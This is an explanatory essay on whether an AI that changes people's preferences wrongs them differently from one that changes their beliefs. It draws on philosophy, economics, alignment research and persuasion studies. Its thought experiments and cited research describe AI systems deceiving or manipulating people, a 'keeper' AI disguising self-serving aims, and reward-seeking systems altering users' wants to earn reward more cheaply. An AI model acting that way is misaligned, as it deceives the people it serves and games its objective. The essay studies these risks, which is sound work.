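# Whether an AI that shapes what people want differs morally from one that shapes what they believe

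## What is the difference between changing a belief and changing a preference?

People accept an outcome partly because of what they believe and partly because of what they care about. An AI system that advises people, keeps them company or runs their surroundings can therefore get them to accept something by changing either their beliefs or their preferences. Philosophers have long argued about manipulation, autonomy and desires that adapt to circumstance, and AI researchers have more recently begun to ask what happens when a system that learns what people want also affects what they want. Both groups face the question of whether changing someone's preferences is a different kind of wrong from changing their beliefs, a worse one, or the same wrong done by other means. This question is easiest to see in a case where both changes have the same result.

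### One trip and two ways to prevent it

Suppose that a woman lives in a residence run by an AI, and that she is thinking of a day trip to the coast. On a scale where a day at home counts as 0, she values the outing at 10 and an accident on the road at −100. She believes that the risk of an accident is 2 per cent. If V stands for how much she values the outing and p for the risk she believes in, the trip is worth

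V − 100p

to her, which comes to 10 − 2 = 8. That beats staying at home, so she goes.

One AI convinces her that the risk is 15 per cent, so the trip is now worth 10 − 15 = −5. Another AI does not change her estimate of the risk but lowers her enjoyment of the outing from 10 to 1, so the trip is now worth 1 − 2 = −1. She stays willingly in both cases, and an observer who saw only her choice could not tell which AI had influenced her.

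Someone then tells both residents the true risk, which is 2 per cent. The first resident recalculates, gets 8, and travels. The second learns nothing, because she already believed the risk was 2 per cent, and the trip is still worth −1 to her. If the road became perfectly safe, she would go, but the outing would be worth only 1 to her instead of 10, because news about the road cannot restore the value she used to place on the outing.

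An AI could also change the formula's third number by making the resident dread an accident more. If she counted an accident as −600, with the risk and the enjoyment unchanged, the trip would be worth 10 − 12 = −2. This too is a change in what she cares about, and learning the true accident figures would not undo it.

### What beliefs and preferences answer to

A preference is a ranking of outcomes or options by how much a person wants them. The resident's preference for going over staying is a derived preference, because it rests on a belief about what going leads to and changes when that belief changes. Her liking for the coast and her aversion to injury are fundamental preferences if she holds them for their own sake and would keep them through any correction of her factual beliefs. The first AI did change a preference, since it reversed her ranking of going and staying. But it did so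 by changing a belief, and it left her fundamental preferences unchanged.

The example does need one stipulation. Suppose that the resident valued the outing at 10 only because she expected to meet her sister there. An AI that told her, falsely, that the sister had moved away might bring the 10 down to 1, and this would look just like the work of the second AI. Yet a telephone call from the sister would restore the 10. That AI changed a belief. In the example proper, the resident values the outing for itself, and the second AI has changed that. (Some philosophers doubt that actual minds divide so cleanly.)

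Direction of fit is the usual explanation for why corrections change beliefs but not desires. Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration in 1957. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his list, he has made a mistake in his shopping and should change what is in the basket. If they don't match the detective's record, the record is wrong. A belief is like the record because it should match the world, whereas a desire is like the list because the world has to change to match it.

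Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, tried to replace the metaphor with an account of what beliefs and desires do. Roughly, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is not, whereas a desire that it be so tends to persist and disposes the person to bring it about. A resident stuck indoors can perceive that she is not at the coast and still want to be there.

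On this account, the first AI has given the resident a belief that the accident figures ought to dislodge. The second AI has given her a lukewarm attitude to the coast, and looking at the coast cannot show her that the attitude is mistaken. Smith speaks only of tendencies, however, so a false belief that is open to correction may never be corrected. False beliefs often outlast the evidence against them, and an AI that controls everything the resident reads could keep her believing the figure of 15 per cent indefinitely.

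Smith's account is part of a larger argument, taken from David Hume, that belief alone never moves anyone to act. To have a motivating reason is to have a goal, a goal is a state that the world must fit, and only desires are states of that kind. If the argument is right, someone can change a person's action by changing either her beliefs or her desires. It would also follow that the first AI depends on the resident's own values. If she had not cared about accidents, the trip would still have been worth 10 to her after she heard the 15 per cent figure, and the falsehood would have had no effect on her choice.

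### Forms of influence

What an influence changes is a separate question from how it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya by giving her reasons and is unwilling to use force. It lists ten other tactics he could use, including making her feel guilty, nagging her, exaggerating the advantages of his plan and heightening one of her fears. Philosophers typically distinguish manipulation from coercion and from rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons or evidence to assess. An AI that locked the gate of the residence would be using force, and it could leave the resident's beliefs about the road and her liking for the coast unchanged.

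Whether all influence between force and rational persuasion counts as manipulation is disputed. Some accounts define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, but if bypassing means what subliminal advertising supposedly does, none of Irving's ten tactics qualifies. Other accounts define it as trickery that induces a faulty belief, desire or emotion. These explain guilt trips well but have trouble with nagging, which tricks nobody. Accounts based on pressure have the opposite problem. As a loose working definition, manipulation is influence that is neither force nor rational persuasion and that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. Trickery accounts treat deception, which gives a person a false belief, as a special case of manipulation.

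Two other methods are conditioning, which builds up a response by repeated pairing or reward, and direct alteration, which changes the attitude itself, for example with a drug or an implant. In the resident's case, each method can be paired with each target.

| Form of influence | Aimed at her belief about the road | Aimed at her liking for the outing |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | The AI shows her sound evidence about the risk | The AI gives her reasons to value the outing less, if reasons can reach such a liking at all |
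| Deception | The AI shows her forged accident figures | The AI can act only through a false belief about what the outing offers |
| Manipulation | The AI dwells on one dreadful crash until 2 per cent feels like 15 | The AI makes her feel guilty about enjoying herself |
| Conditioning | The AI sounds an alarm at each mention of the road until she expects danger | The AI pairs each outing with nausea until the coast repels her |
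| Direct alteration | The AI implants the conviction that the risk is 15 per cent | The AI dulls the pleasure she takes in the coast |

Most methods of influence can change either beliefs or preferences, so the method alone does not show which is being changed. Deception is the exception, because it changes what people want only by changing what they believe. This makes it easy to compare the two AIs unfairly. Someone who imagines the belief-shaping AI telling a lie and the preference-shaping AI administering a drug will probably judge the second more harshly, but they may be reacting to the drug rather than to the change in preference. A fair comparison would use the same method for both, for instance by comparing an implanted belief with an implanted dislike.

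Influence also differs in scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the term "ordinary manipulation" for tactics like those Irving might use on Tonya, which affect a single choice. In global manipulation, which appears in debates about free will, someone programs or reprograms all or most of a person's mental states, typically by neurological engineering, supernatural intervention or brainwashing. Many philosophers think global manipulation takes away the victim's free will altogether, but few have asked whether ordinary manipulation does the same on a small scale.

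The resident who has lost her taste for the coast has suffered something closer to the ordinary kind of change. She still has her other attitudes, which give her some means of noticing it. She may remember that she loved the sea, find her indifference odd, and resent it. A resident whose whole outlook an AI has rebuilt would lack those means, because the attitudes she would use to judge the change were produced by it. An AI in daily contact with someone for years might move that person from the first condition to the second by small steps, none of which would look like reprogramming.

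### The steward and the keeper

The argument so far applies whatever the AI's reason for wanting the resident at home. Here, a steward is an AI that has power over people's circumstances and uses it for their good. A keeper has the same power, but its arrangements serve its own ends, whatever the people in its care say about those arrangements. A steward might discourage trips because it has good evidence that this resident is not healthy enough for them. A keeper might discourage them because each outing ties up a vehicle and energy that it could use for something else.

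The residents may be unable to tell whether they live with a keeper or a steward. A keeper that needs calm and cooperative residents has reason to keep them warm, well fed and entertained, so its daily conduct can closely match a steward's. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes, define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Other writers think the manipulator hides the intention, so the target knows that someone is influencing her but is mistaken about the purpose. Either sort of concealment would let a keeper pass for a steward. Manipulation can also be open, though, as when a teenager nags a parent for a phone.

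An AI that can alter preferences can prevent the disagreements that would probably reveal when its aims conflict with the resident's good. If a trip would do her good but the AI would rather save the power, she would normally ask to go, and the AI would have to refuse or give way. But if the AI has lowered the trip's value to her from 10 to 1, she does not ask, and if a visitor inquires, she says truthfully that she would rather stay in.

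It also doesn't follow that a steward may do as it likes. Most people think manipulation can be wrong even when it benefits its target. The encyclopedia's example is again Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to return. Irving may be right, on balance, to manipulate her into keeping to her decision, but it would be better to help her by other means. The words "steward" and "keeper" describe whose ends an arrangement serves, which doesn't settle whether a steward may turn a 10 into a 1.

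### How the question entered AI research

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, brought the problem to a wide audience in *Human Compatible* (2019). He used the example of social media algorithms that select content, which are typically designed to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what is shown. An algorithm can do this by learning what users like and showing it to them. Russell pointed out that it can also change users' preferences so that their clicks become more predictable, and he added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The user's mind is part of the environment the algorithm acts on, so an algorithm that learns to maximise its reward can learn to modify that mind.

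In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview about *Human Compatible*, Russell distinguished filter bubbles, which narrow what people see, from his own claim that the algorithms gradually change what people want. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing...*, a forum post that quotes the passage, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this but doubts that existing ones do, because making people more predictable is hard.

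Russell's later chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives a version of the warning that applies more directly to stewards. As in the book, he proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to defer to people and to let them switch it off. But he lists the plasticity of preferences among the unsolved problems, including how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change over time and how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to change preferences "in order to make them easier to satisfy".

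An AI can have an incentive to change people's preferences even when its objective sounds benevolent. The click-maximising algorithm, by contrast, has a bad objective to begin with, and it can make users more predictable without making them content. Suppose an AI is rewarded for leaving no resident worse off, by her own ranking, than she could have been. If a resident values a trip to the coast at 10 and staying home at 2, keeping her home leaves her 8 short. The AI can close that gap by taking her to the coast, or by lowering her enjoyment of the trip to 1 so that home becomes her best option. Both earn full reward, but changing her preference doesn't require a vehicle. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) analyses such incentives formally.

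*Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a reader's account of the book, reports that Russell also asks whether it would ever make sense for someone who prefers A to choose to prefer B. The resident, asked in advance, would have good reason to refuse, because a future in which she no longer cares to go to the coast is worse by 8 when judged by her present liking for it. Correcting her beliefs, by contrast, helps her get what she already wants. Some people would welcome a change in preference, such as a smoker who would be glad to lose the craving. He has a meta-preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have or how they may be changed.

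Ashton and Franklin (2022) wrote that Russell's passage about the algorithm and the user's mind prompted their paper, *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) called for a "Preference Science" to study how AI systems change what people want. They gave meta-preferences an important place in it and distinguished preference change in general from permissible preference change and from preference manipulation. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far a system may shift a person's preferences or beliefs. It lists belief distortion separately from manipulation and from preference lock-in, which means holding a person to the preferences of one moment. Limiting both kinds of shift is useful in practice because a cap on changes to fundamental preferences would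 have stopped only the second AI, and a rule against false statements would have stopped the first but perhaps not the second.

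## Can influence on preferences be told apart from influence on beliefs?

Telling both residents the true accident rate distinguished the one who had been misled from the one who had stopped liking the coast. That test assumed that a person's beliefs and values are separate, so an AI can change one without changing the other. Some economists hold that tastes hardly change, so an apparent change of taste must be a change in something else. Some philosophers hold that wanting something is believing that it is good. Even if beliefs and wants are separate in theory, we still have to work out from what a person says and does which of them has changed.

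### Whether tastes change at all

*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) proposes treating tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person. When behaviour changes, it argues, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes, both broadly defined. Music looks like a counterexample because, as the Victorian economist Alfred Marshall remarked, the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become.

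Stigler and Becker replied that people do not want concert tickets as such. They want something that they produce from tickets, time and skill, which in this case is "music appreciation". In simplified notation,

M = M(t, S)

where M is the amount of appreciation, t is the time spent listening and S is the listener's stock of training and experience. Past listening adds to S, and a larger S makes each further hour more productive. The listener's ultimate preferences rank music appreciation against everything else, and these never change.

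Suppose an hour of listening to music gives a newcomer 2 units of appreciation, and after some years it gives her 5. A unit that used to take her thirty minutes now takes twelve, so she consumes more of it, just as people buy more of something when its price falls. Stigler and Becker called the capacity she has built up a form of "consumption capital" and used the same idea to explain heroin addiction. Taking heroin now means that a user needs more of it later to produce the same euphoria, so he may take more and more of the drug while getting less euphoria from it.

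Stigler and Becker's treatment of advertising comes closest to the case of a persuasive AI. John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertising creates desires, and Stigler and Becker replied with the example of a household that buys jewellery for social prestige. If an advertisement convinces the household, rightly or wrongly, that one designer's pieces bring twice as much prestige as it had thought, prestige from those pieces seems to cost half as much. On this account, the household buys more because the advertisement has changed its belief about the jewellery, not its taste for prestige.

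If every influence on wants worked like that, no AI could do what the second AI did to the resident. But the music example works differently, because S consists of skill and experience rather than beliefs. On Stigler and Becker's view, an AI that dulled the resident's pleasure in the coast would have reduced her capital for enjoying it. She would want seaside enjoyment as much as ever but would get a tenth as much of it from each visit. Learning the true accident rate would not restore that capital. So even if tastes are fixed, learning the facts can undo only some changes in what people choose.

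The relabelling does make one practical difference. A resident who has lost only the capacity to enjoy the coast still wants that enjoyment, so she has a reason to look for it elsewhere or try to recover the capacity, while a resident who has lost the taste for the coast has no such reason.

Stigler and Becker offered the stability of tastes as a working hypothesis, to be judged by how much behaviour it explains, and not as something they had proved. They said they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. Callahan (2001), in a critique also titled *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, objected that their theory rules out changes of taste by definition. If someone liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla this year, they can always call the difference a change in consumption capital. The objection is fair if their theory is used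 as evidence that an AI cannot change tastes, since almost any change can be described this way. Still, the music example shows that a want can grow without any change in a person's ultimate preferences. An AI that taught the resident to play the piano might change how she spends her evenings without telling her anything false or altering what she fundamentally cares about.

### Changing which features matter

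A person's wants can change while her beliefs, skills and ultimate values stay the same. *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, by Franz Dietrich and Christian List (2009), explains how. In the usual model of rational choice, as they describe it, a person's fundamental preferences are fixed, and her preferences between options change only when she learns something. Dietrich and List wanted to allow for changes that come from experience or psychology instead.

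In Dietrich and List's model (*Where do preferences come from?*, 2013), each option has many properties, but only some of them, the "motivationally salient" ones, move the person at a given time. The person has a stable way of weighing combinations of properties, and she ranks the options by weighing the salient properties of each. Her preferences can therefore change when a property becomes salient or stops being salient.

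For example, a resident can have lunch in the dining hall, which is sociable and noisy, or in her room, which is quiet. She gives company a weight of 6, noise −5 and quiet 2, and each option's score is the sum of the weights of its features that move her. At first only company moves her, so the hall scores 6 and her room 0. Then an AI remarks every morning on the clatter in the hall, until noise and quiet move her too. The hall now scores 6 − 5 = 1 and her room 2, so she eats alone. She always knew that the hall was noisy, and the weights have not changed.

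In this case, she has no false beliefs to correct. But her change of mind is also unlike losing a fundamental preference, since she may go back to the hall once the AI stops talking about the clatter. A simple division between misinforming people and changing their deepest values therefore leaves out influencing preferences by redirecting attention.

The model can be applied too broadly, though. If, because of the AI, company never again affected the resident's choices or feelings, one could still say that she gives it a weight of 6 and that it has only stopped being salient. But a weight that has no further effect on her is a poor reason to say that her values have survived. The claim that only salience has changed is more convincing when her old preference returns once the AI stops directing her attention.

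### Whether wanting is a kind of believing

Smith defended the Humean view that beliefs and desires are different kinds of state. The simplest opposing view is that a person wants something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. If so, the AI that made the resident like the coast less also changed her belief about how good the outing would be.

David Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and *Desire as Belief II* (1996) that this view conflicts with standard decision theory. Let A be the proposition that the resident goes to the coast, and G the proposition that her going would be good. To keep things simple, suppose that going is either good, with value 1, or not good, with value 0. The view then says that the value she places on going always equals her probability that going is good:

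V(A) = P(G)

Lewis added two assumptions. The first is that people conditionalise on what they learn, ruling out the possibilities it excludes and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest. The second is that learning that A is true does not change the value of A, because V(A) already measures how good things would be if A were true. Suppose the resident learns that she will go. The equation implies that the value she places on going becomes P(G | A), the probability that going is good given that she goes. But the second assumption implies that this value has not changed, so P(G | A) must equal P(G), whatever else she has learned.

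That equality cannot hold in general, because ordinary news can make P(G) and P(G | A) differ. Suppose she gives A and G a probability of 1/2 each and treats them as independent. The four combinations of true and false then have a probability of 1/4 each. A reliable friend now tells her that at least one of A and G is true, which rules out one combination and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. G is true in two of the three, so P(G) is now 2/3. She also goes to the coast in two of the three, but G is true in only one of those, so P(G | A) is 1/2.

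Huw Price (1989) replied that the equation should have used the conditional probability from the start, so that V(A) = P(G | A). In the example this gives 1/2 both before and after the friend speaks, and the contradiction disappears. Lewis answered that the revised equation amounts to a different doctrine, on which everyone necessarily has certain desires, whatever they believe. Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit (2004) found another way to avoid the contradiction. If what counts as "good" depends partly on the judge's own state of mind, G may stand for different propositions before and after the news, and Lewis's argument then fails. Lewis's second assumption is also open to question. It is plausible if V(A) measures how welcome it would be to learn that A is true, but it can fail if V(A) measures what A would bring about, because learning that one will do something can be evidence about one's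 circumstances.

Lewis's argument therefore rules out the simplest version of the view but not more complicated ones. It also leaves open whether beliefs about value cause desires. The resident might lose interest in the coast because she becomes convinced that day trips are frivolous. If such judgements can be true or false, an AI that talked her into a false one has misled her about something on which she could be corrected. An AI could then change some preferences through deception without saying anything false about what the outing is like.

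But this would not turn every preference into a belief. A person can agree that sea bathing has no special merit and still love it, and evidence about its merit has no bearing on that liking. The question matters more for attitudes that rest on moral judgements, such as concern for animals or for people in distant countries. If those judgements can be mistaken, an AI that weakened the concern may have done so by spreading an error. Otherwise, the concern is more like the liking for sea bathing. Even if moral judgements can be true, nobody can settle a moral dispute with something like an accident statistic.

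### What choices can reveal

Even if beliefs and preferences are distinct, an observer who wants to know which of them an AI has changed must usually start from the person's choices, which reflect both together. Decision theorists call this an identification problem. For example, two residents, Ruth and Clara, must each choose between a concert in the garden and a film indoors.

| | Ruth | Clara |
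|---|---|---|
| Chance of rain, in her opinion | 25% | 50% |
| Value of the concert if dry | 8 | 12 |
| Value of the concert if wet | −8 | −4 |
| Value of the film if dry | 2 | 3 |
| Value of the film if wet | 4 | 2 |
| Expected value of the concert | 4 | 4 |
| Expected value of the film | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Clara thinks rain is twice as likely as Ruth does, but she cares half as much about what happens if it rains. She puts the chance of dry weather at 50 per cent and Ruth puts it at 75, so the table multiplies Clara's values for the dry outcomes by 75/50, or 1.5, to compensate. Probability times value is then the same for both women in each kind of weather. Both choose the concert, and if the same scaling applies to everything they value, they will agree on every other choice that depends on the rain.

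Offering them bets on the weather does not help, because a prize paid out in the rain is also worth half as much to Clara. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the standard way of deriving probabilities from choices, avoids the difficulty by assuming that a prize is worth the same whatever the weather, but the choices themselves cannot confirm that assumption.

Giving both women the same evidence does not always tell them apart either. Suppose they see dark clouds, which are twice as likely before rain as before dry weather. Ruth's estimate rises to 40 per cent and Clara's to about 67 per cent, and both switch to the film. Their choices differ only if both replace their own estimates with the same figure. If each accepts a forecast of 50 per cent, the concert is worth 0 to Ruth and the film 3, so she switches to the film. Clara already believed 50 per cent, and she still goes to the concert. Correcting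 a belief can therefore tell them apart, provided each really adopts the new figure.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general result about machines that try to learn what people want by watching them. It models a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases and errors. Any reward function is compatible with any pattern of behaviour, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that behaviour. Watching the person in more situations does not help, because the result holds even if the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

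Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior seems unlikely, on its own, to reveal what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. By that measure, some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Any sensible explanation also has a rival of about the same complexity in which she wants the exact opposite and acts against her own wants. The argument depends on a "reasonable" choice of programming language, which nobody has managed to define precisely.

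In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confident play that his hand is better. Her wants are opposite in the two explanations, but her beliefs differ too, so both lead to the same call. Armstrong and Mindermann say that in practice one could tell which is right by watching what she does when she knows Bob's hand, which is the correction test again. But they also say that people who interpret each other this way already share many assumptions about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone cannot supply them.

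The same gap appears when an AI interferes with someone. The paper's appendix models an AI that can make a person behave as though she had a new reward function. The result can be described as her rationally pursuing new wants, or as her keeping her old wants but behaving in ways that no longer serve them. Both descriptions fit everything she does. If a resident stays at home after such interference, her behaviour alone cannot show whether the AI changed her preference or only stopped her from acting on it.

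### What AI systems learn about people

Developers commonly train AI systems on a reward function estimated from people's choices and ratings, so the identification problem affects what those systems treat as a preference. In the appendices to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and his co-authors explain that the usual methods assume a person is fully informed and makes only random mistakes. The methods therefore attribute anything else that affects her choices to her preferences. They may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose, or that people who click on misleading headlines prefer them.

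Carroll and colleagues therefore say that these methods learn a person's "cognitive state", which includes beliefs, moods and biases as well as preferences. Their formal model, the Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), uses a single symbol for this entire state. The symbol changes whether an AI frightens the resident with forged accident figures or dulls her liking for the sea, and the model need not distinguish between the two changes.

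They regard this as a limitation. They write that it seems strange to say someone's reward function has changed when only her beliefs about the world have. They also doubt that a person's reward function has changed when she turns down breakfast because she has just eaten. But they argue that separating beliefs from rewards requires a normative choice. Even if beliefs get their own symbol, the designer still has to decide whose beliefs to use in scoring what the AI does. Using the beliefs the person actually holds would let the AI improve its score by deceiving her. The designer could instead score each outcome as she would judge it if her beliefs were correct, but this gives her informed judgement priority over her actual one. It would also penalize the AI for the forged figures but not for the dulled liking, because correcting her beliefs would not restore the liking.

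Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran take the other course in *Constructive Alignment* and keep the two apart from the beginning. They describe a person at time t by a preference state θ and a belief state b, alongside the state of the outside world, x. All three change together, depending on what the AI does, a, and on the way designers have set up the interaction, m:

(x, θ, b) at time t + 1 ~ P( · | x, θ, b, a, m at time t)

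The present states, the AI's action and the design of the interaction together determine the probabilities of the next states. Within this model, one can at least ask whether an AI has changed θ, b or both. The limit on belief distortion, which applies to b, covers factual error but not moral disagreement.

Kanwal and Tran use separate symbols, θ and b, but say that both quantities are hidden, so the AI has to infer them from behaviour, feedback and language. Ruth and Clara would choose alike despite having different values of θ and b. Language offers the best hope of telling them apart, because an AI can ask each woman how likely she thinks rain is. But answers are uncertain evidence about preferences. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, although the two figures carry the same information. Kanwal and Tran conclude that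 asking people what they want can itself shape what they want.

Beliefs and preferences also affect each other. In earlier research, Kanwal and Tran found that mistaken folk theories can shape students' educational preferences and that correcting the theories changes those preferences. In such a case, influencing beliefs (b) also changes preferences (θ). If the students wanted to study a certain way only because they thought it worked, their preference was derived from that belief. We can use separate symbols to record that both changed, but we also need to know how they are connected to tell whether the preference was fundamental.

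### What correcting a belief can settle

A correction gives clear evidence when the person accepts it and nothing else changes at the same time. If the resident comes to believe that the risk is 2 per cent and immediately wants to travel, the false figure was keeping her at home. This conclusion doesn't require a general theory of the mind, and it holds even if Stigler and Becker are right about tastes.

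If she still wants to stay, the result is harder to interpret. She may not trust the person who corrected her, or her real reason may be a different belief, such as that her sister has moved away. The AI may also have left her so preoccupied with one dreadful crash that the true figure makes no impression. More troublingly, a false belief can cause a lasting change in preference. A resident who stays at home for ten years because of forged accident figures may lose her taste for the sea through lack of practice. By then the truth would not bring the taste back, and the test would suggest that the AI had changed her preferences directly, when it had only lied about the road.

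A return to the old choice can also mislead. Suppose the AI raises her estimate of the risk to 15 per cent and lowers the value she places on the outing from 10 to 5. The trip is then worth 5 − 15 = −10 to her, and she stays at home. Once she learns the true risk, it is worth 5 − 2 = 3, and she goes. An observer would probably conclude that the AI had changed only her estimate of the risk, although she now values the outing half as much as before. To detect that loss, someone would need to know how much she valued the outing before the AI arrived, which cannot be inferred from her decision to go.

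## What have AI systems been found to change in people?

In the imagined residence, we could stipulate which of the resident's attitudes an AI had changed. Researchers who study actual users have to choose what to measure, and their choices have included factual beliefs, views on policy, moral judgements, donations and the wish for an AI's company. The evidence is strongest for changes in policy attitudes and single choices, measured right after a conversation. None of the studies described here shows a lasting change in a fundamental preference.

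### Everyday conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. (Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.) They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values.

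Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince him that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might instead pressure him into the view that economic needs should come before the environment, without changing what he believes about the forest. Or he might keep his beliefs and priorities but submit a public comment, written by the AI, that does not express them. The first two cases resemble the two AIs in the residence.

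A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion, meaning signs that a conversation could lead to it. They also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. The rates of severe distortion potential in the table come from Anthropic's own summary of the research.

| Kind of distortion | What counts as potential | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred |
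|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI could distort what the user believes, for instance by confirming a delusion | 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgement | The user hands moral judgements over to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

The category "potential for distorted value judgements" covers users who keep asking the AI whether they are in the wrong and accept its verdicts. People can do this without any change in what they care about, so being in this category doesn't show that a user's values have changed.

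The lack of confirmed cases also doesn't show that nobody's values changed. Sharma and colleagues could detect a distorted value judgement only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. But people regret a judgement only while they still hold the values it went against. A resident who let an AI talk her out of a trip to the coast would have nothing to regret if she no longer loved the coast. Sharma and colleagues were therefore least likely to detect the most complete changes in values.

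The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received more approval than average. Approval fell below average where there were signs that a distorted value judgement or action had actually occurred, but it stayed above average where users had come to hold false beliefs.

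These ratings are weak evidence that people mind distorted values more than distorted beliefs. The signs that researchers used to identify distorted judgements and actions often included regret, so those conversations were likely to get poor ratings anyway. A user who adopts a false belief usually doesn't know it is false, and so has no reason to complain.

The two kinds of conversation also developed differently. When the risk was to users' beliefs, they typically brought a suspicion or a grand claim about themselves, Claude endorsed it, and they built on the endorsement, so the potential for distortion grew as they talked. When the risk was to their value judgements, users kept asking Claude to judge one situation, often a romantic relationship, and the potential for distortion mostly stayed the same. In both kinds, users generally sought Claude's judgement and seldom resisted it.

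All these figures depend on another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, which read the conversations and rated each kind of distortion as absent, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its ratings fell within one step of a human's. That is a loose standard, because it counts a severe rating from the model and a moderate one from the human as agreement. Small errors can also distort counts of rare cases. A rate of 1 in 2,100 is about 700 of the 1.5 million conversations, and the model would produce about that many if it wrongly rated 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not precise estimates.

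The boundary between the categories is also uncertain. If Claude tells a user that her partner is manipulative, it both describes his behaviour and condemns it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that such character judgements may belong under reality or under value judgement, depending on how closely they concern questions of value. The separate rates for beliefs and values therefore only partly distinguish the two.

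### Factual beliefs and policy attitudes

Experiments can measure people's views before and after a conversation with an AI and compare them with a control group. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and in 2026 Costello and colleagues reported that language models can also talk people into such theories. Both studies concerned beliefs about what has happened. A person's attitude to a policy is harder to classify as a belief or a desire, because it depends on both what she thinks the policy would do and what she cares about.

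*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured policy attitudes in three of its four experiments, which together involved 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

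| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems moved attitudes by about 13 points in each experiment. Among participants who had opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group. The debaters had chosen the topics, done paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but their results did not improve significantly.

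The AIs' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. The debaters averaged 54 words a message and spent about a minute and a half on each, while the AIs averaged 294 words and answered in under a second. When the researchers held the AIs to roughly human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

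Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how far attitudes moved. An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025, similarly found that supplying information was the most effective strategy for AI persuaders and that the number of checkable claims predicted their success. The AIs in the new experiments were instructed to use that strategy.

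The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants' suspicion that the AI had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was wrong.

These results make it likely that much of the change came from changes in belief. If someone opposes a rent cap because she thinks it would reduce the supply of housing, and an AI gives her a dozen reasons to think otherwise, her new support is a derived preference. Her concern for people who need somewhere to live may not have changed. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a large number of arguments might instead persuade people by making the case seem strong. An AI can also use facts to draw attention to one consideration and away from others. Comparing ratings before and after a conversation can't distinguish between these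 possibilities.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants for their views again, and 2,782 people replied. In this group the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A single text conversation with an AI can thus affect people's views for months, though about six-sevenths of the effect had faded. The fading does not show whether the conversations had changed beliefs or preferences, since people can forget what they learned and can also lose enthusiasm for something.

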